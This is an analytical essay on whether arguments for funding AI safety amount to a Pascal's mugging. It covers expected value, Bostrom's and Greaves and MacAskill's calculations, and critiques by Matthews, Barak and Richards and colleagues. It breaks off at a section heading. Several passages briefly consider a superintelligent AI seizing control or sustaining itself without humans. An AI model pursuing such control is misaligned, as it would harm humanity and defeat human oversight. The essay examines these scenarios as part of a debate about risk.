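# Is the Case for Reducing AI Risk a Pascal's Mugging? The Objection from Machine Learning Researchers and the Replies

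## What is a Pascal's mugging, and which argument about AI is accused of being one?

Since the early 2000s, some philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have argued that reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential, does more good than almost anything else people could do with their money or careers. Much of their concern is with AI. In one version of their argument, a donation to AI safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe by a very small amount, but a catastrophe would wipe out a future that could hold a vast number of lives. Multiplying the two, they conclude that the donation does more good than an ordinary charity can.

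Some machine learning researchers reject this reasoning. They compare it to Pascal's wager, a seventeenth-century argument for believing in God, or to a modern version called Pascal's mugging. In the mugging, a stranger with no credibility promises a philosopher a reward so vast that the philosopher, trusting the arithmetic, hands over his wallet. These researchers argue that if the arithmetic is a bad reason to pay the stranger, it is also a bad reason to pay for AI safety.

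### Expected value and the wager

The expected value of an option is the sum, over all its outcomes, of each outcome's value times its probability. A lottery ticket with a one in ten chance of paying £100 has an expected value of 0.1 × £100 + 0.9 × £0 = £10, so somebody who maximises expected value would buy it at £8 but not at £12. Now suppose a rescue service can either save 10 people for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 2,000. The expected values are 10 lives and 20 lives, so the maximiser takes the gamble, even though it has a 99% chance of saving nobody. If the service faces the same choice every day for many years, gambling each time saves about twice as many people, which is a large part of why the rule looks sensible. When the choice comes only once, the results can't average out, so the rule needs some other defence.

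Blaise Pascal, the French mathematician, applied this kind of reasoning to religion. If God exists, the believer gains an infinite reward. If God does not exist, the believer has given up some finite amount of worldly pleasure, *c*. If *p* is the probability that God exists, the expected value of believing is *p* × ∞ − (1 − *p*) × *c*, which is infinite for every *p* above zero. A person who thinks God's existence very unlikely therefore has the same reason to believe as a person who thinks it likely. However, tossing a coin to decide whether to believe has the same expected value as believing, because half of infinity is still infinity. Because of difficulties like this one, a sceptic can blame the wager's conclusion on the use of infinity and still trust expected value everywhere else.

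### Two versions of the mugging

That escape is not available in the mugging, because every number in it is finite. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, invented the case in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The reference entry *Pascal's mugging* on LessWrong, the forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, describes the case as a finite analogue of the wager.

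The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is 3 to the power 3 to the power 3 and so on, with more than 7.6 trillion 3s, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

Most people first respond that nobody should believe the stranger, and that a bigger threat deserves less belief than a smaller one. Yudkowsky argued that the second claim is hard to make precise. Formal versions of Occam's razor, such as Solomonoff induction, give a hypothesis a starting probability based on the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it, and each extra bit halves that probability. But a program's length hardly limits how much it can do when it runs. Suppose that adding one more arrow to the threat lengthens the program by 20 bits. The probability then falls by a factor of about a million, while the number of victims grows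 by a factor too large to write in ordinary notation. The product of the two keeps growing as the threats get longer, so a maximiser who reasons this way ends up paying. The same problem affects every choice, because each has some remote hypothesis attached to it on which 3↑↑↑3 lives depend, and those hypotheses would outweigh every ordinary consideration.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, retold the story without the computer science in *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a three-page dialogue in the journal *Analysis*. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in exchange for a larger sum tomorrow. Pascal declines. When the mugger raises the sum to 20,000 livres, Pascal replies that he thinks this promise is even less likely to come true. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks how likely it is that he will use them to keep any promise he makes.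 Pascal answers one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶).

The blog post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* reprints the following calculation. The 10 livres in Pascal's wallet are worth one happy day to him, and he values each extra happy day equally, however many he already has. A promise of 10 quadrillion extra happy days would make the bargain exactly fair, but the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal's expected gain is therefore 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days, in exchange for one. He admits that he sees no flaw in the mathematics.

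Yudkowsky has complained that this version misses his problem. A quintillion days is a small enough prize that he would put the odds of meeting a magician below one in 10¹⁸ and refuse. To offset a probability penalty for complexity, the prize has to grow at least as fast as a double exponential. Baumann (2009), in a reply that follows the dialogue in the same issue of *Analysis*, identified a different flaw. The mugger gets Pascal to fix a single probability for any promise whatever before naming the prize, so he can always name one large enough. Pascal was right to doubt the offer of 20,000 livres more than the smaller one, but he didn't apply the same reasoning to the later offer.

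Setting the odds low enough to be safe from any mugger also makes a person unable to learn that the stakes really are enormous, as Yudkowsky explained in a follow-up, *Pascal's Muggle*. Suppose a stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives, 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰, for five dollars, and the listener gives this a probability below one in a googolplex. The stranger then snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears in the sky. Even if this evidence multiplied the odds by a trillion trillion, they would still be far too small to matter, so the listener would have to go on calling the stranger a fraud whatever he saw.

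### Three complaints that share a name

Critics who call an argument a Pascal's mugging may be making any of three objections, and one can apply to an argument when the others don't.

People who call an argument a Pascal's mugging may mean that its source is not credible. The stranger in the alley wants the victim's wallet, offers no evidence, and raises the promised reward to make up for how unlikely the victim thinks it is. A defender of the argument can respond by giving evidence or by pointing out that the people making the claim had nothing to gain from it.

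They may instead mean that the decision theory is fanatical. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that for any certain good, however large, some tiny chance of a sufficiently larger good is better. *The case for strong longtermism*, by the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021), is the best-known defence of the thesis that effects on the far future are the most important factor in which of our options is best. The paper addresses the charge of fanaticism with a choice between saving a thousand lives for sure and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has an expected value of a million lives, a thousand times that of the safe option, but taking it almost certainly means that a thousand people die and nobody is saved. Nobody in this example could be lying, and the odds are known exactly, yet many people who generally favour expected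 value still refuse the gamble. More evidence would not change their minds, because they already accept the probability and object to how much weight the theory gives it, though some philosophers think they are wrong to refuse.

The remaining complaint is that Pascal made up his probability of one in 10 quadrillion. Had he said one in 10²⁰, the mugger's offer of 10¹⁸ happy days would have had an expected value of a hundredth of a day, and Pascal would have kept his wallet. Nothing in his experience favours one figure over the other, so his decision depends on an arbitrary choice. Someone can make this complaint and still bet on tiny probabilities that have been measured, such as the odds in a fair lottery. Greaves and MacAskill discuss this complaint as one about arbitrariness and say they have some sympathy with it.

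### Bostrom's multiplication

A later dialogue, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, connects the mugging in the alley to the future of humanity. The mugger returns, but he no longer claims magical powers and instead brings published papers, which Pascal checks online. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. With an average of a billion people alive at a time, around ten quadrillion people could still come to exist, provided that nothing kills humanity off first.

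Bostrom (2003) had given much larger numbers long before in *Astronomical Waste*, which estimates how many lives are lost for each century that humanity delays settling space. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10¹³ stars, and that hardware built around one star could perform 10⁴² computer operations per second. He estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. These figures imply that 10³⁸ simulated people could live at once, so a century's delay loses about 10³⁸ lives, or some 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that software can be conscious, he repeated the calculation with 10 billion biological humans around each star and still found a loss of more than ten trillion lives a second.

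Bostrom argued that humanity's chance of ever reaching other galaxies matters far more than how soon it gets there, because galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone can influence last for years or decades. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He concluded that, for a standard utilitarian, the duty to maximise expected utility reduces to minimising existential risk.

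The passage that critics quote most comes from Bostrom's 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He started with a cautious estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, all on Earth. From this he correctly calculated that lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, has an expected value of 10⁸ lives, which is a hundred times a million.

He then considered a future of digital minds, which he estimated would contain 10⁵⁴ years of subjective experience, or about 10⁵² lives of a hundred years. He wrote that even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, lowering existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" does a hundred billion times as much good as saving a billion people.

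Bostrom's inputs do not yield his stated result. A 1% chance of 10⁵² lives is 10⁵⁰ expected lives. One billionth of one billionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻², or 10⁻²⁰, so the product is 10³⁰ lives. Bostrom's figure, a hundred billion times a billion, is only 10²⁰. It is too small by a factor of ten billion, or by a factor of a trillion if one reads 10⁵⁴ as a count of whole lives, as some critics have. The correct product supports his conclusion even more strongly. But it is odd that a calculation can be off by ten orders of magnitude without affecting the conclusion, and that oddness is close to what makes readers think of the mugger.

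### What a donation buys, according to Greaves and MacAskill

Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* put a price on reducing the risk, which neither of Bostrom's papers did. It imagines a philanthropist called Shivani who has $10,000 to give away. The draft assumes an expected 10¹⁵ future people, based on a 1% chance that humanity lasts another billion years with 10 billion people in each century. It then supposes that $1 billion of well-chosen grants would cut the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 0.001%, and that smaller gifts would cut it proportionally. A billion dollars would then save an expected 10¹⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10¹⁰ lives, and Shivani's $10,000 would save 100,000. Spent on bednets against malaria, which the draft says save a life for every $3,500, the same $10,000 would save about three people.

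The arithmetic is right, but the 2019 draft doesn't derive the 0.001%. The 2021 version derives it from two estimates. It puts the chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century at no less than 0.1%, which it considers highly conservative next to experts' estimates of 1% to 10%, and it estimates that $1 billion of careful spending would avert at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. One per cent of 0.1% is 0.001%, the same figure as in the 2019 draft.

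Their estimate of the number of future people did change. The main estimate is now 10²⁴, with a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ that leaves out both space settlement and digital minds. On these figures, $100 for AI safety is worth a trillion, a million or 100 lives respectively, and all three multiplications are correct. For a gift of Shivani's size, the main estimate gives a hundred trillion lives, where the draft gave a hundred thousand. That billionfold increase comes entirely from the larger estimate of future people, not from any new finding about AI.

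Greaves and MacAskill ran the same calculation for other dangers. The figures below are lives saved, or their equivalent, per $100. They now assumed that bednets save one life for every $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

| Spending | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's asteroid survey, up to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
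| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

Of the causes donors can still fund, only AI safety beats bednets in the right-hand column, which assumes the smallest future, but its estimate also has the least evidence behind it. The asteroid figures draw on counts of objects and on the share of the sky that astronomers have searched, although they also include guesses about whether an impact would kill everyone. For AI safety, Greaves and MacAskill say outright that no hard quantitative evidence exists to guide such estimates.

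On their restricted estimate, AI safety spending does only as much good as spending on bednets if $1 billion lowers the risk by one in 400 million, which is 4,000 times less than they assume. A sceptic could believe the effect is that small. On the main estimate, the break-even point is about one in four quintillion, and hardly anyone could claim to know that a billion dollars of research achieves less than that. With a future of 10²⁴ people, doubts about whether the research works hardly affect the comparison. A critic who has spent a career watching research projects fail will reasonably find this suspicious.

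### The risk and the difference a donor makes

Two probabilities in this calculation are easy to confuse. One is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People in the field call a person's estimate of this chance their p(doom). The other is the probability of making a difference, which is the amount by which a given action lowers that chance.

In the 2021 paper, p(doom) is 0.1%, or one in a thousand. A billion dollars lowers it to 0.099%, a reduction of one in 100,000, and a gift of $10,000 lowers it by one in ten billion. This last number involves a small slip, because the paper's discussion of fanaticism starts from $10 billion instead of the $1 billion used elsewhere. Starting from $10 billion should give one in 100 billion. Either way, the reduction from the donor's gift is at least ten million times smaller than the risk itself.

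An action can't reduce the risk by more than p(doom), and it may reduce it by far less. So a researcher can consistently believe that AI has a 10% chance of destroying humanity and that a personal donation has only a minuscule chance of preventing this. The charge of fanaticism concerns the donation, so replying that 10% is a large probability does not answer it. The reply is relevant to what a government should do, because a government can spend enough to reduce the total risk by an amount that people would notice in other parts of life. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the case is less clear for individuals than for society as a whole.

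A critic could say that either number is made up. They might doubt that anybody knows the chance of an AI catastrophe, or they might accept the 0.1% but ask what basis there is for claiming that a billion dollars prevents one catastrophe in a hundred.

### The premises that carry the weight

The argument depends on counting future people's welfare in full. Greaves and MacAskill first assume that the value of an outcome is the total welfare in it, so a happy life that never begins is a loss. On person-affecting views, it is not a loss, because if humanity dies out, the people who would have lived later never exist and so cannot be worse off. Bostrom conceded in 2003 that, on such a view, extinction would deprive some six billion people of about 40 years of life each, ignoring the chance that people now alive might live to enjoy a settled galaxy. He placed that loss in the same range as those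 from poverty and disease, so preventing extinction would not automatically come first.

Greaves and MacAskill avoid the difficulty with an argument specific to AI. A superintelligent system that took control, or a dictator who used one, might go on to run a civilisation as populous as any that free people would have built. The number of future lives would then be about the same with or without the catastrophe, and safety work would make those lives better, which nearly every moral theory approves of. The argument also has to assume that the welfare of AI systems matters, because many of the inhabitants might be AI systems.

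The argument also requires that benefits count equally whenever they occur. At a discount rate of 1% a year, which the 2019 draft uses as an example, everything after the next hundred years combined counts for less than those hundred years, as long as population and welfare hold steady. The authors say that even a modest rate of this kind would defeat the argument, but that almost no moral philosopher defends one.

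A second premise is the size of the future, and estimates of it can depend on a small probability that has nothing to do with AI. The scenarios that Greaves and MacAskill consider run from 10¹⁴ lives, for a humanity confined to Earth, to 10⁴⁵, for digital minds spread across the Milky Way. When numbers are this far apart, the largest dominates the average. A 0.01% credence that biological humans fill the Milky Way, a scenario with 10³⁶ lives, adds 10³² expected lives, and the total cannot fall below that however likely the smaller scenarios are. Giving humanity an even chance of having no future at all only halves the estimate. So the argument multiplies a small chance by a vast payoff twice, once to estimate the expected number of future people and again to value the donation. Aware of this, Greaves and MacAskill give the restricted estimate for readers who do not want speculative scenarios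 to drive the whole case. On that estimate the argument for AI safety still stands, with a margin of 4,000.

The argument then depends more heavily on its third premise, tractability, which is that people today can shift the odds in the right direction. For most actions, the effects on the distant future are unpredictable and, as far as anyone can tell, cancel out. Greaves and MacAskill answer that some conditions tend to last once the world enters them. Extinction is one, and rule by a superintelligence with fixed goals could be another, so changing which of these conditions the world enters has a lasting effect. Their 1% figure is a net estimate that assumes safety work helps more often than it backfires. They think it would be too pessimistic to say that such work is no more likely to succeed than to do harm. That is fair, but it is far from a reason to choose 1% rather than 0.01%.

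The last premise is that we should maximise expected value. The first three premises supply only a small probability and a large number, and a person could accept both and still decline to act on their product, just as many people decline the one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion lives. Greaves and MacAskill name this premise among the weakest points in their case, alongside their cost-effectiveness figures and the problem of how to act when nobody can foresee the long-run effects of anything. They tentatively conclude that the argument survives, mainly because the known alternatives to expected value also have unattractive consequences.

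## Which machine learning researchers raised the objection, and what did they say?

The journalist Dylan Matthews wrote a widely shared early version of the objection after attending a conference of effective altruists on Google's campus in the summer of 2015. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with their money and careers. In Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), Matthews praised the movement's record on global poverty and factory farming but worried that it was becoming a campaign to fund computer science research against an AI apocalypse. Several attendees told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison.

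Since then, only a few machine learning researchers have clearly made the same comparison in print, and two essays contain most of what they said. Researchers who doubt the danger from AI more often give reasons unrelated to Pascal.

### Matthews and the wizard

When Matthews expressed doubts at the conference, people commonly answered that even a very small chance of reducing AI risk beats fighting poverty, because 10⁵² future people might depend on it. The blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021) reprints his response, in which he imagines a wizard who says humanity will die out unless you give him $10 to cast a spell. Even if you think the chance that the wizard is right is far below one in a quadrillion, the attendees' reasoning implies that you should pay, since the expected gain is around 10³² lives. Matthews called this a Pascal's mugging and said that such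 reasoning could justify almost anything.

Matthews also objected to the probabilities themselves, which he called "literally just made up". Suppose that a $1,000 donation to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, lowers the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷. If 10⁵² lives are at stake, the donation saves an expected 10³⁵ lives. If it lowers the risk by only 10⁻⁶⁶, it saves a tiny fraction of one life. Matthews had no faith that anyone understood the risk well enough to tell these two cases apart. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted the passage at length in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015).

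A third worry was about motive. Matthews wrote that the computer science majors had convinced each other that the best way to save the world was to do computer science research. People question the mugger's credibility on the same grounds, since he also stands to gain if his victim believes him.

### The replies of 2015

Alexander answered by taking the number 10⁻⁶⁶ literally. He described a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when, within a few moments, a tornado sucks him into the air, a meteorite hits him and a terrorist bomb blows him up. The researcher also holds the winning ticket for his second lottery in a row, and on the same day a presidential election between two particular candidates ends in a tie. Alexander multiplied rough odds for each event and got 10⁻⁶⁵. Anyone who gives a safety donation a 10⁻⁶⁶ chance of working is claiming that this whole series of events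 is ten times more likely than the donation working. He concluded that people can't keep adding zeroes until they get the answer they want, and that no believable number defeats Bostrom's argument.

At $4,000 a life, $1,000 of bednets saves a quarter of a life. With 10⁵² lives at stake, a $1,000 safety donation does better if it lowers the risk by more than about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵³. It would not be sensible to assign a probability that small to any ordinary event. But a donation's value depends on the difference between the risk with it and the risk without it, and that difference can be close to zero or negative even if neither risk is tiny. This could happen if safety research sometimes helps and sometimes speeds up dangerous technology. Matthews himself wrote that more AI research might make the catastrophe more likely.

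Alexander's other reply was about asteroids. Astronomers can estimate the yearly chance that a giant asteroid hits the Earth, and it is far above 10⁻⁶⁶. Bostrom's multiplication works for asteroids as well as for AI, so somebody who objects only to invented probabilities has to accept the argument when it is about asteroids. Matthews could still reject it, but he would have to rely on the wizard example and say that small chances of vast benefits are a bad guide to action even when the chances are known.

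In *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (2015), Ryan Carey pointed out that Yudkowsky had invented the mugging as an unsolved puzzle, not as advice, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had disowned the argument from tiny probabilities years before. He also accused Matthews of confusing uncertainty with scepticism, arguing that someone who has no idea whether advanced AI is dangerous should assign that a probability nearer 50% than 10⁻¹⁵. Carey complained that critics would dismiss people worried about AI whatever their background, calling them self-serving if they were computer scientists and uninformed if they were not.

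Carey's point about uncertainty holds for p(doom) but not for a small donation's chance of success. A commenter on his post noted that nobody could reasonably give $1,000 a 25% chance of success, given what is known about the cost of such work, and that the lowest reasonable estimate is much harder to find. The same commenter had attended the conference and confirmed that people there used the argument Matthews reported.

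The institute, known as MIRI, responded to the article by calling it a common misconception that work on AI safety rests on a very small chance of disaster. So the organisation Matthews used as his example rejected the argument that some of its sympathisers were repeating to a reporter. Matthews was right about what he heard, but he had not shown that the case for AI safety depended on that argument.

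### Boaz Barak on measurement

Boaz Barak's 2022 essay *Why I am not a longtermist* quotes the same sentence from Bostrom that Matthews had quoted, about a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. Barak is a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard who also works on machine learning. He does not mention Matthews, and his objections come largely from the habits of his field.

Barak began by separating three beliefs that often go together: longtermism as a moral philosophy, the belief that humanity faces a serious chance of destruction within decades or a century, and the belief that AI is the most serious source of that danger. He argued only against longtermism. He said he might dispute particular calculations about near-term risks but fully agreed that people should think about them and act.

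His first argument is about precision. Physicists do not report a measurement to three significant digits if their instrument is accurate to one. Barak thinks forecasts of events decades away are accurate to a factor of ten at best, so claims like Bostrom's made no sense to him. He thinks the problem is worse because these probabilities are degrees of belief.

Barak gave the example of an estimate of existential risk that combines the answers of 1,000 experts. He wrote that what one of them ate for breakfast would probably shift the result by more than 0.001%. If the estimate is a simple average, a bad breakfast that leads one expert to say 11% instead of 10% raises it by 0.001 percentage points. On Bostrom's figures, reducing the risk by that much is worth far more than 10²⁰ lives. Greaves and MacAskill expect $1 billion of spending on AI safety to reduce the risk by the same amount.

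The breakfast example concerns the level of the risk, whereas a donor needs to know how much a donation would change it. A driver who knows a lorry's weight only to the nearest tonne can still be sure that a two-kilogram brick makes it two kilograms heavier, because the brick can be weighed separately. Nobody has a way to measure the effect of AI safety research, and Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that a billion dollars would avert one catastrophe in a hundred is a judgement unsupported by measurement. So Barak's doubt is justified, but the lack of any such measurement is a better reason for it than the breakfast example.

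A tenfold error would not overturn the conclusion either. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of the future, AI safety beats bednets by a factor of 4,000. If their p(doom) and their estimate of what the money achieves are both ten times too high, AI safety still wins by a factor of 40. Barak makes the stronger claim that his objection needs. He says that the most anyone can say about far-off existential risks is something like "extremely likely", "possible" or "can't be ruled out", and that putting numbers on these phrases is futile. Anyone who accepts this has no probability to use in an expected value calculation.

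### Living people and measurable goals

Barak's next objection is moral as well as statistical. He could not accept a philosophy that puts "abstract armchair calculations" ahead of living people when there is so much suffering now. He cited Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that $100 for AI safety saves a trillion lives in expectation, and their advice that individuals fund it rather than poverty reduction in the developing world. He doubted that people today can foresee what will matter in a hundred years, because nuclear war, climate change and AI safety all became worries only within the last century or so. Even if our choices have drastic effects on later generations, he expected those effects to be chaotic.

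Longtermists often argue that suffering in another millennium is no less bad than suffering now, just as suffering in another country is no less bad than suffering nearby. Barak answered that we should care less about events so distant that we can't observe them. There may be trillions of sentient beings elsewhere in the universe whom our actions could somehow affect, and he implied that nobody bases their life on this possibility. A reader asked in reply whether people on Jupiter would therefore matter less. The reader also raised a harder question. Drivers on fast roads already trade some lives for convenience on the basis of probabilities, so why shouldn't we make such trades for future people?

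What counts as a sacrifice also matters. Suppose a donor gives $10,000 to AI safety when the same money spent on bednets would have saved two or three people. Those people are worse off than they might have been, but the same is true when somebody spends $10,000 on a car, and few would call that sacrificing them. Barak's rule that we should "first do no harm" has more force against another danger he described: a calculation that includes trillions of future lives could excuse almost any harm to people now. No donor to AI safety has to accept that reasoning, but a person who follows expected value without any other moral limits would.

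He also argued that people cannot improve what they cannot measure. If a research grant lowers the chance of extinction from 10% to 9.99%, nobody can observe the change, so nobody can learn whether the grant worked. By contrast, people can track progress on climate change by carbon emissions and on disarmament by the number of warheads. Barak accepts an imperfect proxy if it leads to new ideas and gradual improvement. Theoretical computer scientists made great progress by studying how slowly an algorithm runs on its worst possible input, even though most real inputs are easier. Machine learning researchers similarly use benchmarks and training objectives that only roughly match the real task.

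The reader who brought up Jupiter considered this a very weak criticism of longtermism, since people improve their marriages without measuring them. That seems unfair to Barak, because a couple can at least tell after a while whether they are happier. A better reply is that choosing a proxy already requires some opinion about the risk. We count warheads because we think having fewer makes a catastrophic war less likely, though nobody has measured that probability. Barak admits that the link between proxy and risk may be loose, but he has to accept that rough judgements about whether something raises or lowers a risk are worth something.

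His last argument uses the Neanderthals. He says most researchers think modern humans outcompeted them with better tools and social organisation. Neanderthals could have avoided extinction only by getting better at things that would also have improved their daily lives. Barak contrasts this with a nuclear war fifty years from now. In hindsight, humanity might have done better to stay in the Middle Ages and never discover physics, but no society would make such a sacrifice to avoid a hypothetical disaster. He concludes that long-term dangers can be reduced only through a series of short-term improvements that people can check. For nuclear weapons, this means diplomacy, monitoring and dismantling the arsenals one warhead at a time.

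In practice, this position allows a lot of AI safety research. Barak advises anyone worried about a long-term danger to look for mathematical questions, computational challenges or testable predictions that might help address it, because the work will have achieved something even if the danger never arrives. Many safety researchers would describe their jobs that way.

### Where Barak mentions Pascal

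Barak mentions Pascal only once in the essay, when he explains why talk of trillions of hypothetical beings puts people off. He says there is a reason why Pascal's wager is "not such a winning argument", and that he has never met anyone who chose a religion because it had the grisliest hell. His point is about longtermism and persuasion, not probability. He does not call AI safety a Pascal's mugging, although his complaint about Bostrom's numbers is close to the one that Matthews made under that name.

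His main concession, in the same passage, is that if somebody makes a convincing case that humanity faces a real chance of total destruction in the near term, he thinks most people would agree that we should act, whether extinction is twice as bad as the death of half the world's population or a zillion times as bad. He also observes that many longtermists worry about particular risks because they think those risks are likely soon, not because they want to shave 0.001% off some danger in the year 1,000,000, so they don't need the astronomical numbers.

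Barak reposted the essay a year later on LessWrong, where many readers shared the views he was criticising. One commenter there drew a comparison with used-car buyers, who will listen to a salesman who promises to save them $1,000 but walk away from one who promises infinite utility. Another, who agreed with most of the essay but still identified as a longtermist, suggested that the argument from tiny chances was a simplification meant to get people to care, like telling children that electrons go round in circles.

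### An AI version of Pascal's wager

In 2023, four AI researchers made the comparison with Pascal directly in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*. They were Blake Richards, a computer scientist and neuroscientist at McGill University; Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google; and Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, who work at the University of Montreal. They were responding to a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco. The statement, signed by many well-known AI scientists, called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

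Most of their essay argues that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is "extremely unlikely", though not impossible. They say that one species drives another to extinction by competing for resources, hunting or altering the environment, and that AI at the time did none of these. AI systems depended on people for electricity, chips and data centres, so a superintelligence would presumably want to keep people alive. It could manage without them only if mining, shipping, power generation and chip-making were all fully automated. They expect such automation to take a long time and to give people many chances to notice and step in.

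They then imagine someone asking whether we have a duty to future generations to address the danger "no matter how unlikely". They compare this to Pascal's wager, with eternal damnation in place of the infinite reward, and complain that an infinite loss leaves no room for debate about priorities. They add that most AI researchers would refuse to ban graphics chips or bomb data centres, and infer that these researchers do not really accept the AI version of the wager.

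This criticism does not quite fit the statement it answers, which contains no calculation and does not mention future generations. The critics introduced the question about duty themselves. Bostrom, Greaves and MacAskill do make the calculation, but with finite numbers. (Barak made a similar mistake when he wrote that preventing an infinitely bad outcome would have infinite utility.) A critic can repair the objection by replacing infinity with 10⁵², since a number that large also outweighs every competing concern, but the argument is then Pascal's mugging rather than Pascal's wager. The point about data centres is weaker still. A person could put the risk at 10% and oppose bombing them because it would kill people, fail to stop the research and perhaps start a war.

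Richards and colleagues are more persuasive on attention. They argue that governments pass a limited number of laws each year and academics can study only so many problems, so making AI extinction a top priority would take effort away from surveillance, biased systems and the effects of AI on workers. They support some research on improbable disasters, but don't want it to displace work on harms that are already happening. They cite asteroids as a real threat on which society rightly spends little. Alexander had used asteroids against Matthews, and the example supports his argument at least as well as theirs, because NASA has already paid to find most of the large ones.

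Their appeal to Pascal depends on their estimate of the danger. To persuade a colleague who puts p(doom) at 10%, they would first have to win the argument about supply chains and automation, and after that they would hardly need Pascal. Barak's objection to Bostrom's numbers doesn't have this weakness, because he leaves open how likely an AI catastrophe is.

### How common is the objection?

Many researchers reject the case for AI risk without using any of this reasoning. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the danger is negligible. This is a view about AI, and a person who holds it can still believe that expected value is the right guide to action, because a small enough probability makes the expected loss small for any fixed number of lives. Other critics rank the danger below other risks. The writer Dylan Evans, for example, argued in *The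 Great AI Swindle* (2015) that this century faces many risks more pressing and more probable than superintelligent machines.

The best evidence on what ordinary researchers think about these arguments comes from interviews with 97 AI researchers that Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, conducted in February and March 2022. Gates picked 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. Gates's *Interviews* reports the results and includes transcripts from the 83 researchers who agreed to share them.

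Three quarters of the researchers said at some point that humanity would eventually build very general, highly capable AI. Of these, 32% expected it within 50 years and 40% expected it in 50 to 200 years, with some giving more than one answer. They were split on whether such systems would be dangerous because they might fail to do what their designers intended. Those who disagreed commonly said that:

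- researchers would solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI;
- humans also fail to do what others want, which puts some limit on how much worse AI could be;
- developers would test systems and catch the faults before releasing them;
- designers would not give a system the kind of goal that causes the trouble;
- AI does not need to match human intentions perfectly.

None of these is a complaint about multiplying small probabilities by vast numbers. The closest view in Gates's summary, which 11 researchers expressed, is that advanced AI is less dangerous than other large-scale risks. The summary gives no count of researchers who mentioned Pascal.

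The interviews don't show that the others would have accepted Bostrom's arithmetic, because the main questions were about whether AI might become dangerous, not about whether a minuscule chance of saving the far future should outweigh helping people today. Many of the interviewees may never have heard that argument. While 76% had heard of AI safety in some form, only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In a comment on Gates's *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), Gates added that most of the interviewees had not thought much about the world more than 50 years ahead. The interviews also took place before the release of ChatGPT, which made many researchers reconsider how soon advanced AI might arrive.

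People who defend AI safety, however, seem to hear the charge often. Four months after the Google conference, Wiblin (2015), in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, asked people to stop falling back on it. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, still addressed both people who make the charge and people who answer it by citing a high p(doom). Neither post gives a count of the critics or identifies them as machine learning researchers. It seems fair to conclude that the charge is familiar in debates about effective altruism, that a handful of technical researchers have published versions of it, and that nobody has measured how many of their colleagues agree.

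### Four complaints to test

A head count would not settle whether the critics are right. Their writings contain four complaints that need separate answers.

The first objection is that the expected value calculations are ill-defined. Vaden Masrani, a machine learning researcher, argued that nobody can calculate an expected value over all possible futures. If he is right, estimating the inputs more carefully does not help.

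Matthews and Barak complained instead that people make up the probabilities. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, later argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Defenders could answer this objection with better evidence, or by showing that the conclusion holds for every reasonable estimate.

The charge of fanaticism is the complaint that tiny chances should not govern our choices. The reply to it has to come from decision theory, not from evidence.

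The final objection is that people alive today lose out. It would still apply even if the sums were well-defined and the probabilities reliable, because a critic may deny that possible future people have the same claim on our help as a child with malaria. But the objection is much weaker if AI is likely to kill that child too, and Barak said he would agree to act in that case.

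## Can an expected value over all possible futures be calculated?

Every calculation of what AI safety is worth to future generations assumes that the far future has an expected value. In *against longtermism* (2020), Vaden Masrani, then a graduate student in machine learning at the University of British Columbia, argued that this value is undefined. He was responding to a 2019 draft in which Greaves and MacAskill assume 10¹⁵ future people in expectation and on that basis rank AI safety above bednets. Masrani also posted the essay, under the title *A case against strong longtermism*, to the Effective Altruism Forum, where it set off a long argument.

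### Masrani's proof

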